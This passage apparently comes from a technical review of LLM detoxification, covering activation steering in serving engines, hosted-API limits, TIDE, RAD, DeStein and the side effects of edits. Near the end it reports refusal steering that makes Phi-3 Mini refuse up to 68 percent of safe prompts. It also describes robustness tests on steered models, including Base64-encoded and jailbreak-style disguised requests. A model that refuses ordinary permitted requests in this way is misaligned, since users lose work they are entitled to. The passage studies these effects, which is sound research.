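A simple hook works well for one user, but companies usually serve models with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which processes many requests at once. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how these engines merge tokens from different requests into one array for every pass. If one user has just sent a five-token prompt while two others are each waiting for their next token, the array has seven rows, and the hook would steer all seven even if only the first user needed steering.

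The software therefore has to track which rows belong to which request. The plug-in in *vLLM Lens* looks up where each request's rows begin and end. OrigaMI, the system built by Blum and colleagues, stores a yes-or-no entry for whether each edit applies to each request, and checks it before changing a row.

Engines also save time with CUDA graphs, which record all the GPU operations in a forward pass. The GPU replays the recording without returning to Python, so an ordinary Python hook never runs. An engineer can turn CUDA graphs off, which makes generation much slower, or include the steering edit in the recording. The recording fixes the memory addresses but not the values stored there, so the steering vector and its strength can still change between requests.

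Shared caches can cause a less obvious error. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions, so engines store the keys and values for those instructions and reuse them. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on security weaknesses in such caches, describes this practice as common in open-source systems and commercial APIs. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), vLLM identifies each stored block by its tokens, the blocks before it and a few optional labels.

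None of these labels specifically identifies a steering vector. So if one request steers the shared instructions and the next doesn't, the second could receive altered keys and values. The operator should be able to prevent this by giving each steering setting its own "cache salt", an optional label that can be set for each request. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that OrigaMI doesn't yet support different edits for requests that share a cached beginning.

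### Which engines and toolkits support editing?

vLLM and SGLang have no built-in way to edit hidden states. Their extension points expose only the final logits, according to *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on reading activations in live systems. Logits are enough for SWAI, for example, but not for steering. In March 2026, vLLM added a way to export hidden states, using code by Schmitt-Ulms (2026). Exported states are useful for fitting SASA's classifier. Running SASA is harder because it needs the hidden state that follows each candidate token before it can choose one.

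Several plug-ins let vLLM edit activations. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) wraps each layer to change its output and supplies ready-made vectors for eight kinds of task, with toxicity among the examples. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a settings file that lists the layers, the vector and the strength, and each request can override them. Its November 2026 version includes the edits in CUDA graphs by default. Ching-Yun Ko also led the work on SASA, but SASA isn't among the plug-in's listed uses. IBM's toolkit runs SASA on models loaded through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower than vLLM at serving many users.

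The next table compares the overhead of editing. The time-per-token figures come from Blum and colleagues, who steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared each tool with unsteered vLLM. NNsight and TransformerLens are research tools for inspecting models.

| Software | Edits hidden states? | Reported cost of steering |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM or SGLang without plug-ins | No | Not applicable |
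| TransformerLens | Yes | 443% more time per token |
| NNsight | Yes | 154% more time per token |
| EasySteer | Yes | 4 to 12% fewer tokens per second with one vector |
| OrigaMI | Yes | 1.2% more time per token |

EasySteer's figures come from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Blum and colleagues found that its more complex edits, which can't run inside a single CUDA graph, reduced throughput by up to 39 percent. Xu and colleagues report that EasySteer generates text 11 to 22 times faster than two older steering libraries. Most of that speedup probably comes from vLLM itself, since the older libraries run on Transformers and process fixed batches.

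Running a full SAE takes more time and memory than adding a vector. In OrigaMI, an SAE on one layer raised the time per token by 3 to 9 percent, and SAEs on five layers raised it by 14 to 43 percent. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five SAEs took up 11.5 GB of memory on each of four GPUs, which reduced the number of requests the server could handle at once from about 50 to 35. SCAR and SRE would have this overhead too, but the tiers of Goyal and colleagues would not, because they need only a few vectors once the search is over.

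### What hosted APIs allow

A model's developer has full access to it, and some developers already read hidden states in live products. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the same access in principle, but in practice is limited by their hardware and inference engine.

Customers of hosted models have far less access. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, which includes GPT-6 Astra among the available models, lists text, images, audio and files as inputs. Customers can't send embeddings or edit hidden states, so they can't use steering vectors, SASA or TIDE.

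Some hosted models allow a simple change to the output probabilities. Microsoft's reference for the OpenAI models on Azure describes a `logit_bias` setting, which adds a number from −100 to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. The numbers stay the same for the whole request, so the setting works as a word filter, but RAD needs new scores at every step. A customer could imitate RAD by requesting one token at a time, scoring the most likely candidates and sending back the text with the chosen token added, but a 200-token answer would take 200 requests.

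Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often don't allow even this. Microsoft's 2025 guide to these models lists `logit_bias`, token probabilities, temperature and top-p as unsupported. A user quotes the error message that GPT-5 models typically return when asked for token probabilities in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many APIs, the newer GPT-6 Astra behaves like the GPT-5 reasoning models and takes no temperature setting while it reasons.

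Companies that host open models could offer customers more access. vLLM Lens and vLLM Hook both accept steering settings with each request, so a host could let customers pick a vector and a strength. The host would then have to keep different customers' edits and caches separate.

Anyone who can use a model can prompt it. In OpenAI's API, a customer can put a rule such as "Never insult anyone" in a developer message, which the model should follow whatever the user writes. Prompting suits chat models better than the base models used in much of the detoxification research, because a base model is trained to continue text and may treat the rule as just another sentence.

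A customer can also check the answer before showing it to anyone. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts and responses by type of hazard, needs only text, so it works with any hosted model. If an answer fails the check, the customer's program can request another. This takes extra time and money, and the program has to hold back at least part of the answer until the check finishes.

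### SWAI: steering with word counts

For someone who can adjust logits but not hidden states, SWAI is one of the simplest options. It needs no second model, only two sets of labelled texts. To reduce toxicity, SWAI would first count how often each token appears in the non-toxic and toxic texts. With a and b for the token's two counts, and A and B for the total number of tokens in each set:

s = log(a / (A − a)) − log(b / (B − b))

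z = s / √(1/a + 1/b)

The first formula is positive for tokens more typical of non-toxic text. The second divides by an estimate of the uncertainty, so a rare word can't get a high score by chance. SWAI also adds a small amount to every count, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The table shows three invented examples, with a million tokens in each set:

| Token | Non-toxic count | Toxic count | s | z |
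|---|---|---|---|---|
| appreciate | 400 | 100 | 1.35 | 12.3 |
| thou | 2 | 0 | 4.62 | 0.6 |
| idiot | 10 | 990 | −3.91 | −17.3 |

"Thou" has the highest s but a z close to zero, because two occurrences are weak evidence.

At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest z. In the earlier example with "energy", "himself" and a swearword, raising the first two logits by 1.5 would lower the swearword's probability from 3.5 to 0.8 percent. SWAI always boosts half of the candidates, so it changes the choice between harmless words, as SASA does. Unlike SASA, it gives a word the same score in every context, so it can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of one.

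The toxicity test in the paper provides little evidence about detoxification. An and colleagues asked for either toxic or non-toxic text and had GPT-4o judge whether the output matched the request. Prompting did badly because it produced toxic text in only 0.5 percent of the cases that called for it, compared with 38 percent for SWAI. In detoxification, such a low rate would be a good result.

The reported accuracies, 50 percent for prompting and 78 percent for SWAI, aren't comparable either. Judging from the published figures, requests for toxic text made up half of the prompting test but only about a third of the SWAI test. Since both methods rarely produced toxic text, the smaller share of such requests raised SWAI's accuracy.

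### How TIDE estimates a direction

Let X be the prompt's embeddings, with one row per token, and let Φ(X) be the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from X. Each round of TIDE has five steps:

1. Generate a continuation from X and score it.
2. Draw N sets of random numbers U₁, …, U_N, each the same shape as X. Generate and score a continuation from every X + μUᵢ.
3. Estimate the direction in which toxicity rises: g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ
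4. Move a fixed distance η in the opposite direction: X ← X − η · g / ‖g‖. If the new embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the original ones, move them back to that limit.
5. Stop if the new continuation scores below 0.5. Otherwise start another round, up to a maximum of ten.

Suppose X has only two numbers and its continuation scores 0.80. With μ = 0.1, a shift along U₁ = (1, 0) gives a score of 0.70, and a shift along U₂ = (−1, 1) gives 0.85. The changes divided by μ are −1 and 0.5, so

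g = ½ · [−1 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (−1, 1)] = (−0.75, 0.25)

TIDE moves the other way, along (0.75, −0.25), mostly toward the first shift, which lowered toxicity, and away from the second, which raised it.

Saglam and Kalogerias call the result near-optimal under standard assumptions, but the estimate is very rough because TIDE tries only eight random shifts per round. A 12-token prompt in GPT-2 Large has 12 × 1,280 = 15,360 embedding values. Even if toxicity changed linearly with the embeddings, the estimated direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about √(8/15,360) = 0.02 with the true one.

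Most of each step is therefore random, and TIDE may work partly as a random search that stops at the first acceptable continuation. In the paper's tests, more shifts per round did not consistently lower toxicity, which fits this explanation. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction is enough. Random steps of the same length with the same stopping rule would be a useful comparison.

Stopping at 0.5 limits the computation and keeps the embeddings closer to the original prompt. It also almost guarantees a low toxic rate when the same scorer judges the final text.

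### What TIDE costs

On Llama 3.1-8B, each round takes 17 continuations, one from the current embeddings and 16 from shifted ones. The average prompt needed 3.15 rounds, or about 54 continuations. vLLM can generate the 17 continuations of a round together, so the delay grows mainly with the number of rounds. Saglam and Kalogerias measured these times on the challenging prompts, in seconds per prompt:

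| Model | TIDE, mean | TIDE, median | RAD, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.99 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 4.54 | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

Saglam and Kalogerias state that TIDE takes no more than 9 seconds, but 9 seconds is the average on Llama. Since half of the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, the other half must have averaged almost 15 seconds or more. They consider the delay mild because TIDE requires no training. It may be mild for background work, but a chat user would notice it.

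The measured continuations were also only 20 tokens long, and longer answers would take more time in every round. TIDE can't show the user an answer until it has generated and scored the whole text, whereas RAD and SASA can release each token as they choose it. At a temperature of 1, scores vary more between runs, so TIDE needs several continuations per shift to get a usable estimate.

In the published pseudocode, TIDE completes at least one round of search even if the original continuation is harmless. Scoring that continuation first would avoid the search for most everyday prompts.

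### Is TIDE a black-box method?

Saglam and Kalogerias say that TIDE treats the language model as a black box, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. TIDE doesn't use the model's hidden states or gradients, but its input is a set of embeddings, which ordinary users can't send.

Even vLLM, which Saglam and Kalogerias used, accepts prompt embeddings only if the operator enables the feature. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns that embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the engine and advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. *Prompt Embeddings*, the guide for NVIDIA's own serving software, lists support with vLLM but not with SGLang or NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The guide also requires access to the model's embedding layer, which is part of the model's weights, or to a compatible substitute, to turn the prompt's words into vectors.

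TIDE needs less access than steering, but it doesn't help customers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. It mainly helps people who run open-weight models, because they can use vLLM without a plug-in that edits hidden states.

A customer with text access and a toxicity scorer could use a simpler method: sample several continuations and keep the least toxic. If each of 17 continuations had an independent 80 percent chance of being toxic, all of them would be toxic only about 2 percent of the time. Sampling would help much less at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated continuations are often nearly identical. Saglam and Kalogerias did not use this method as a baseline, so it isn't clear how much of TIDE's benefit depends on changing the embeddings.

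## How much toxicity do these methods remove compared with the alternatives?

The broadest comparison on one model comes from Saglam and Kalogerias, who reran published methods on GPT-2 Large and rescored all the output with the Perspective API. They generated three 20-token continuations for each of the 1,199 challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1, and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the next larger model in the family.

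| Method | What it changes | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Nothing | 0.591 | 4.13 | 63.9% |
| DExperts | Token probabilities | 0.527 | 4.18 | 56.2% |
| Toxification Reversal | Hidden states | 0.334 | 6.63 | 32.1% |
| GeDi | Token probabilities | 0.297 | 7.46 | 25.0% |
| RAD, β = 50 | Token probabilities | 0.209 | 5.50 | 12.0% |
| RAD, β = 75 | Token probabilities | 0.159 | 6.25 | 6.6% |
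| TIDE | Prompt embeddings | 0.156 | 5.53 | 0.3% |
| RAD, β = 100 | Token probabilities | 0.134 | 7.21 | 4.6% |
| DeStein | Hidden states | 0.116 | 8.72 | 6.2% |

GeDi uses a smaller language model to estimate whether each possible next token fits toxic or non-toxic text. SASA is missing from the table because it had almost no effect at this temperature.

### Reading toxicity and perplexity together

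DeStein removed the most toxicity but more than doubled perplexity. TIDE removed a little less and raised perplexity by a third. There is no obvious way to weigh toxicity against perplexity, so one method is clearly better than another only if it does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. By this test, TIDE is better than Toxification Reversal, GeDi and RAD at β = 75, but neither TIDE nor DeStein is better than the other.

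RAD's adjustable β allows a finer comparison with DeStein. At β = 300, RAD's toxicity was 0.070 at a perplexity of 19.46. A straight line between this result and the one at β = 100 gives a toxicity of about 0.126 at DeStein's perplexity. RAD's gains shrink as β grows, so its true curve probably runs below that line, which would put the two methods roughly level. DeStein also has a strength setting, but Saglam and Kalogerias ran it only at its default, and a weaker edit might have given a better balance between toxicity and perplexity.

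DeStein is the faster of the two steering methods. In the original DeStein study, Li and colleagues found that DeStein added 14 percent to generation time on GPT-2 Large, compared with 73 percent for Toxification Reversal and 246 percent for DExperts.

### Does TIDE win because it can see the scores?

RAD at β = 75 has almost the same average maximum toxicity as TIDE, but it produces a toxic continuation for about 20 times as many prompts. TIDE's stopping rule helps explain the difference, because it focuses the search on exactly the cases included in the toxic rate. RAD applies the same β to every prompt without using the final score.

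TIDE's advantage over RAD is much smaller on Llama 3.1-8B. At nearly equal perplexity (5.21 for TIDE and 5.19 for RAD), TIDE had a toxic rate of 6.0 percent and RAD 9.8 percent. But RAD's average toxicity over all continuations was lower, at 0.150 against TIDE's 0.164.

To check that TIDE had not merely learned to please the Perspective API, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same continuations with Detoxify. They compared TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity. The table puts their Detoxify results next to the original scores:

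| Model | RAD's β | Perspective: TIDE, RAD | Detoxify: TIDE, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50 | 0.156, 0.209 | 0.114, 0.121 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 75 | 0.184, 0.194 | 0.123, 0.127 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 50 | 0.151, 0.206 | 0.112, 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.144, 0.275 | 0.091, 0.237 |

When Detoxify scores the outputs instead, TIDE still leads on every model, but its lead on GPT-2 Large shrinks from 25 percent to 6 percent. Much of that lead was specific to the scorer TIDE had optimised against. The lead holds up well on Gemma and Qwen. The check covers only average maximum toxicity, so it doesn't show how far the toxic rate of 0.3 percent depends on the scorer. Detoxify's training data also came from Jigsaw, so the check is fairly lenient.

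At a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, TIDE lowered average maximum toxicity on GPT-2 Large from 0.912 to 0.324, with a perplexity of 13.98. RAD at β = 100 lowered toxicity slightly less, to 0.366, but had a lower perplexity of 12.22, so neither is clearly better. The toxicity gap was large on Qwen3-4B, where TIDE lowered toxicity from 0.589 to 0.233 and RAD only to 0.481, with perplexities of 7.87 and 7.06 respectively.

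These runs took a lot of compute. TIDE generated eight continuations for each of the nine embeddings it tried per round, or 72 per round. It averaged 2.22 rounds on GPT-2 Large, so a search took about 160 continuations on average.

The toxic rate was zero on both models, which is surprising. An average below 0.5 over eight continuations still allows single continuations above 0.5, and 25 draws for each of 1,199 prompts should produce a few. The scored continuations may have already passed TIDE's own check. Drawing new ones from the final embeddings would show whether this explains the zero rate.

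### The older steering methods on larger models

Saglam and Kalogerias left DeStein and Toxification Reversal out of their tests on newer models because of code built for GPT-2, but the methods themselves aren't limited to it. Li and colleagues had already tested both on larger models in 2024, with 25 continuations per prompt and an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts. These are the average maximum toxicities, with perplexity in brackets:

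| Model | Unmodified | Toxification Reversal | DeStein |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.557 (27.3) | 0.360 (40.7) | 0.203 (37.8) |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.539 (17.7) | 0.413 (84.0) | 0.296 (29.2) |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.622 (16.1) | 0.559 (75.0) | 0.437 (33.3) |
| MPT-7B | 0.506 (14.0) | 0.386 (84.7) | 0.291 (17.7) |

DeStein removed 64 percent of the toxicity on GPT-2 Large but only 30 to 45 percent on the three larger models. Part of the drop may come from the lower strength setting, which was 0.3 for the larger models and 0.38 for GPT-2 Large. Toxification Reversal more than quadrupled perplexity on all three larger models, so its GPT-2 result is weak evidence of its value on other models.

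All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so it is unknown whether DeStein would still match RAD on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 or Qwen3. Newer steering methods have been tested on such models, but mostly against other steering methods. For example, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Its method adds feedback from earlier layers to a plain shift of the mean, and it reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT, Activation Addition, AURA and ITI.

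### Steering against further training

A fair comparison of steering and training must start from the same model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with Olmo-1B, a small open model that they trained from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They also trained versions on the same amount of clean text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They steered 30 attention heads with ITI at three strengths.

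Each cell gives the Perspective score on ToxiGen and then on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale of 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the model's loss on ordinary web text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

| Method | Clean training data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4, 31.2 (2.60) | 49.5, 46.1 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1, 31.0 (2.62) | 29.1, 24.8 (2.62) |
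| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3, 28.0 (2.68) | 37.6, 25.8 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9, 29.7 (2.71) | 27.5, 13.0 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3, 24.8 (2.63) | 16.3, 20.1 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3, 20.4 (2.72) | 8.2, 14.3 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8, 13.3 (2.88) | 2.6, 7.1 (3.23) |

With clean data, medium-strength steering and DPO raised the loss by about the same amount, but steering removed far more toxicity. This comparison is unfair to DPO, because its training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences about answers, and the fine-tuning data were general instructions. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on pairs that differed in toxicity, DPO reduced toxicity more than subtracting a toxic direction did. Goyal and colleagues found that strong SAE steering removed more toxicity than DPO on Gemma, so which method removes more evidently depends on the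 model and the settings as well as the data.

The right-hand column shows that adding toxic training data made the unsteered model worse but the steered model better, up to a share of about 10 percent. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering along the toxicity direction disturbs those concepts less. Results from linear probes on the attention heads modestly support this explanation. When 4chan posts made up 25 percent of the training data, the probes' average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and more heads reached high accuracy.

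DPO also benefited from the toxic data. It then did slightly better than medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts, at a lower loss, but steering still did much better on ToxiGen. One risk of this method is that anyone who switches the steering off is left with a more toxic model than before.

In another same-model test, fine-tuning on non-toxic text reduced toxicity less than DeStein did. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. LoRA lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.543 to 0.473, while DeStein lowered it to 0.353. Perplexity was almost the same (20.4 with LoRA and 20.3 with DeStein), and both methods lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.7 to 53.0 percent.

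### Cleaning the training text

A different way to use training is to rewrite the toxic text that the model learns from. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, do this in four steps:

1. Prompt a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite each hateful text politely while keeping its meaning.
2. During the rewriting, lower the scores of tokens favoured by a small model trained on hateful text.
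3. Produce several versions at different temperatures and keep the one with the best combination of low Detoxify score and similarity to the original.
4. Fine-tune the target model on the rewritten texts.

On ToxiGen prompts about groups that the rewritten texts also covered, this lowered GPT-2 XL's toxic rate from 54 to 18 percent, compared with 48 percent for DExperts and 42 percent for LM-Steer. On LLaMA2-7B, the rate fell from 59 to 16 percent, compared with 45 percent for DExperts and 46 percent for LM-Steer. The paper's abstract gives GPT-2 XL's starting rate as 42 percent, but its results table shows 54.

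The method raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 7.5 to 18.4 and halved the variety of word pairs in its output. DExperts and LM-Steer raised perplexity only to about 11. The experiment also used Detoxify both to choose the rewritten texts and to score the trained model, so the method has a milder version of TIDE's advantage.

Polite rewriting alone achieved little. GPT-2 XL's toxic rate was still 48 percent without the small toxic model in step 2 and with only one version per text. Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean data before pretraining, but in these experiments they fine-tuned models that had already been trained on uncleaned text. They also didn't compare it with any method that edits hidden states, so it is unclear how it compares with DeStein or SAE steering.

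### ToxEdit and the refusal of harmful requests

"Detoxification" is often defined differently for chat models. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as detoxified if it answers harmful requests safely, including requests disguised to get around its safety training. The paper's method, ToxEdit, copies one weight matrix in one layer's MLP and trains the copy to produce safe answers. If a linear classifier detects a harmful request from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, the model uses the trained copy. Otherwise, it uses the original matrix.

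| Model | Safe answers before | Safe answers after ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 14.8% | 97.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 44.4% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.4% | 91.6% |

The classifier prevents the model from refusing everything. With it, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmless requests scored 95 out of 100 for similarity to the original model's answers, compared with 7 without it. DINM, an earlier weight-editing method that applies its edit to every prompt, scored 4.

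These percentages aren't comparable with the GPT-2 results because they measure something different. A polite explanation of how to smuggle goods would count as a failure here but get a low toxicity score from the Perspective API, while an insulting refusal might count as a success and get a high score. Lu and colleagues compared ToxEdit only with other weight-editing methods, so their study doesn't show whether steering would do as well on the same requests.

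### Is a prompt enough?

Prompting requires the fewest resources, so steering should at least remove more toxicity than prompting does. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares a carefully refined safety instruction with SAE steering on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vector combines the ten features that differ most between toxic and neutral text. The paper varies the share of tokens the vector can edit and uses two rules that choose tokens by how toxic the hidden state looks.

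Steering with either rule reduced toxicity more than the prompt did, except when it could edit only a very small share of tokens. But on 200 everyday instructions, editing every token raised Gemma's perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, while the prompt raised it only to 23.5. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, chose the prompted answer over the ordinary one in only 42 percent of comparisons, though.

Both models, like Olmo-1B, were base models, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. With Olmo-1B, the prompt helped on ToxiGen but made no difference on RealToxicityPrompts when the training data were clean. These results therefore don't show that steering beats prompting in the chat systems most people use.

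### How much toxicity is left to remove in newer models?

On ordinary prompts, these methods often remove very little toxicity because the models produce little. Saglam and Kalogerias also used BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts for measuring bias. Without modification, GPT-2 Large had a toxic rate of 1.4 percent on it, Llama 3.1-8B 0.3 percent and Qwen3-4B less than 0.1 percent. DeStein removed nearly all of GPT-2 Large's toxicity on these prompts but raised perplexity from 4.80 to 7.22. If most of a service's prompts resemble these, an edit that is always on makes a lot of harmless text less fluent to prevent a few toxic continuations.

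*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on RealToxicityPrompts. Without steering, 6.5 percent of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic and 6.4 percent of Qwen-3 1.7B's. It started from DSAS, the method in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which uses a probe to set how strongly to steer at each token. With a limit on how much capability the model could lose, DSAS lowered Gemma's rate to 3.5 percent. Editing only the numbers in the hidden state that currently looked toxic lowered it to 0.5 percent.

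The starting rate of 6.5 percent is a share of continuations, while GPT-2's 63.9 percent is a share of prompts, so the two aren't directly comparable. If continuations were independent, about half of the prompts would produce at least one toxic text in ten attempts. The real share is probably lower because toxic continuations tend to cluster on the same prompts.

Chat training doesn't eliminate toxic output on provocative prompts, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a toxic rate of 89 percent. But none of the comparisons described here includes a chat model from 2026.

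### Why results from different papers can't form one ranking

The studies differ in almost every setting that affects the numbers:

| Study | Prompts | Continuations | Toxicity scorer | Fluency or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,199 challenging | 3 of 20 tokens, temperature 0.1 | Perspective | Perplexity of the continuation |
| Li and colleagues (DeStein) | Half toxic, half non-toxic | 25, top-p sampling | Perspective | Perplexity of the continuation |
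| Shao and colleagues | ToxiGen | 25 of up to 20 tokens, top-p 0.9 | Detoxify | Perplexity of the continuation, MMLU |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | 300 from RealToxicityPrompts | Up to 128 tokens, temperature 0.1 | RoBERTa classifier | Perplexity and preferences on everyday instructions |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts | 10 per prompt | RoBERTa classifier | Perplexity on Wikipedia, MMLU |

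Length matters because a longer continuation is more likely to contain an insult. The studies also measure perplexity in different ways. Most compute it on the steered text, but Fereidouni and colleagues measure how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia text, and that measure wouldn't reveal repetitive writing.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computes perplexity over the prompt and continuation together, which understates the damage from steering. Suppose the prompt and continuation have the same number of tokens and the prompt has a perplexity of 20. If steering doubles the continuation's perplexity from 5 to 10, the combined perplexity rises only from √(20 × 5) = 10 to √(20 × 10) ≈ 14.

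Percentage reductions aren't reliably comparable between studies either, because the settings affect some methods more than others. In the original DeStein study, DExperts had the second-lowest toxicity on GPT-2 Large, at 0.270, about half the unmodified level. In the rerun at temperature 0.1, on harder prompts, it reduced toxicity by only 11 percent and ranked near last. Between the same two studies, DeStein's reduction in toxicity grew from 64 to 80 percent, while its increase in perplexity grew from 39 to 111 percent.

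## What do the edits damage, and can the damage be limited?

Besides raising perplexity, steering can lower accuracy on unrelated questions, make a chat model refuse harmless requests, or suppress text that only resembles abuse. Studies disagree about how serious these side effects are, partly because their edits differ in size and location.

### How an edit does harm

A large edit can move a hidden state outside the range that later layers processed in training, as constant SAE steering does. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats the hidden states of ordinary text as lying near a manifold, a curved surface inside the much larger space of possible vectors. The further an edit moves a state from this surface, the less reliable the later layers' output becomes. The paper represents this with a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the edit grows. It assumes this decline, but the assumption fits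 the gibberish that GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B produced at high steering strengths.

According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be about as long as the hidden state it is added to, or longer. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the hidden state by 45 degrees and makes it 41 percent longer.

An edit can also do harm within the normal range, by shifting concepts that overlap with toxicity. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, describes the overlap with a first-order approximation. Let u be the activation of some feature in a later layer. Adding αd to the hidden state changes it by about

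Δu ≈ α · (∇u · d)

The gradient ∇u is the direction in which a small step raises that feature fastest. With α = 2, a later feature rises by about 1 if its gradient has a dot product of 0.5 with d, but by only 0.02 if the dot product is 0.01. A later layer has thousands of features, so d is bound to overlap with the gradients of some that are unrelated to toxicity.

### Refusal steering lowers accuracy

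The clearest evidence of damage comes from work on refusal, not toxicity. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They listed the features active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then used 250 other prompts to test which of those features increased refusals.

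During generation, they held the best feature's activation at 10 or 12, whatever the text, and left the other features unchanged. The table shows refusal rates on Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, and accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (all in percent):

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
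| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, so at the higher setting the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the loss. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model picked answer C far more often than A, B or D.

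Amplifying features other than refusal can also damage the model. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, accuracy sometimes fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The refusal result also held for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60 to 80 percent but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68 to 59 percent.

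### One fixed setting under changed conditions

An engineer who deploys steering usually sets the strength once, and users then write whatever they like. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, imitate this by choosing one strength per method on held-out examples and keeping it fixed through three tests:

- **Control:** The average probability of the intended answer has to be at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are also limits on how much the effect varies.
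- **Capability:** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness:** Under the worst of six changes, the probability of the intended answer has to stay at 80 percent or more of its normal value.

The six changes are a role description before the question, a rule that may conflict with the steering, answers labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, a Chinese translation, a steering vector computed from a tenth of the examples, and a question in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

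The benchmark covers eight behaviours but not toxicity, and it doesn't test SAE steering. Ding and colleagues ran all six changes only for refusal, with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA in the table) and a version of ITI that adds a probe's direction to the residual stream. The last two columns show the lowest share of the normal probability that remained, first with all six changes and then without Base64:

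| Model | Method | Probability of refusing, unsteered → steered | Change in accuracy, points | Lowest share | Lowest share without Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% | 82% |
| | ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% | 89% |
| | ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% | 83% |
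| | ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% | 91% |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% | 83% |
| | ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% | 86% |

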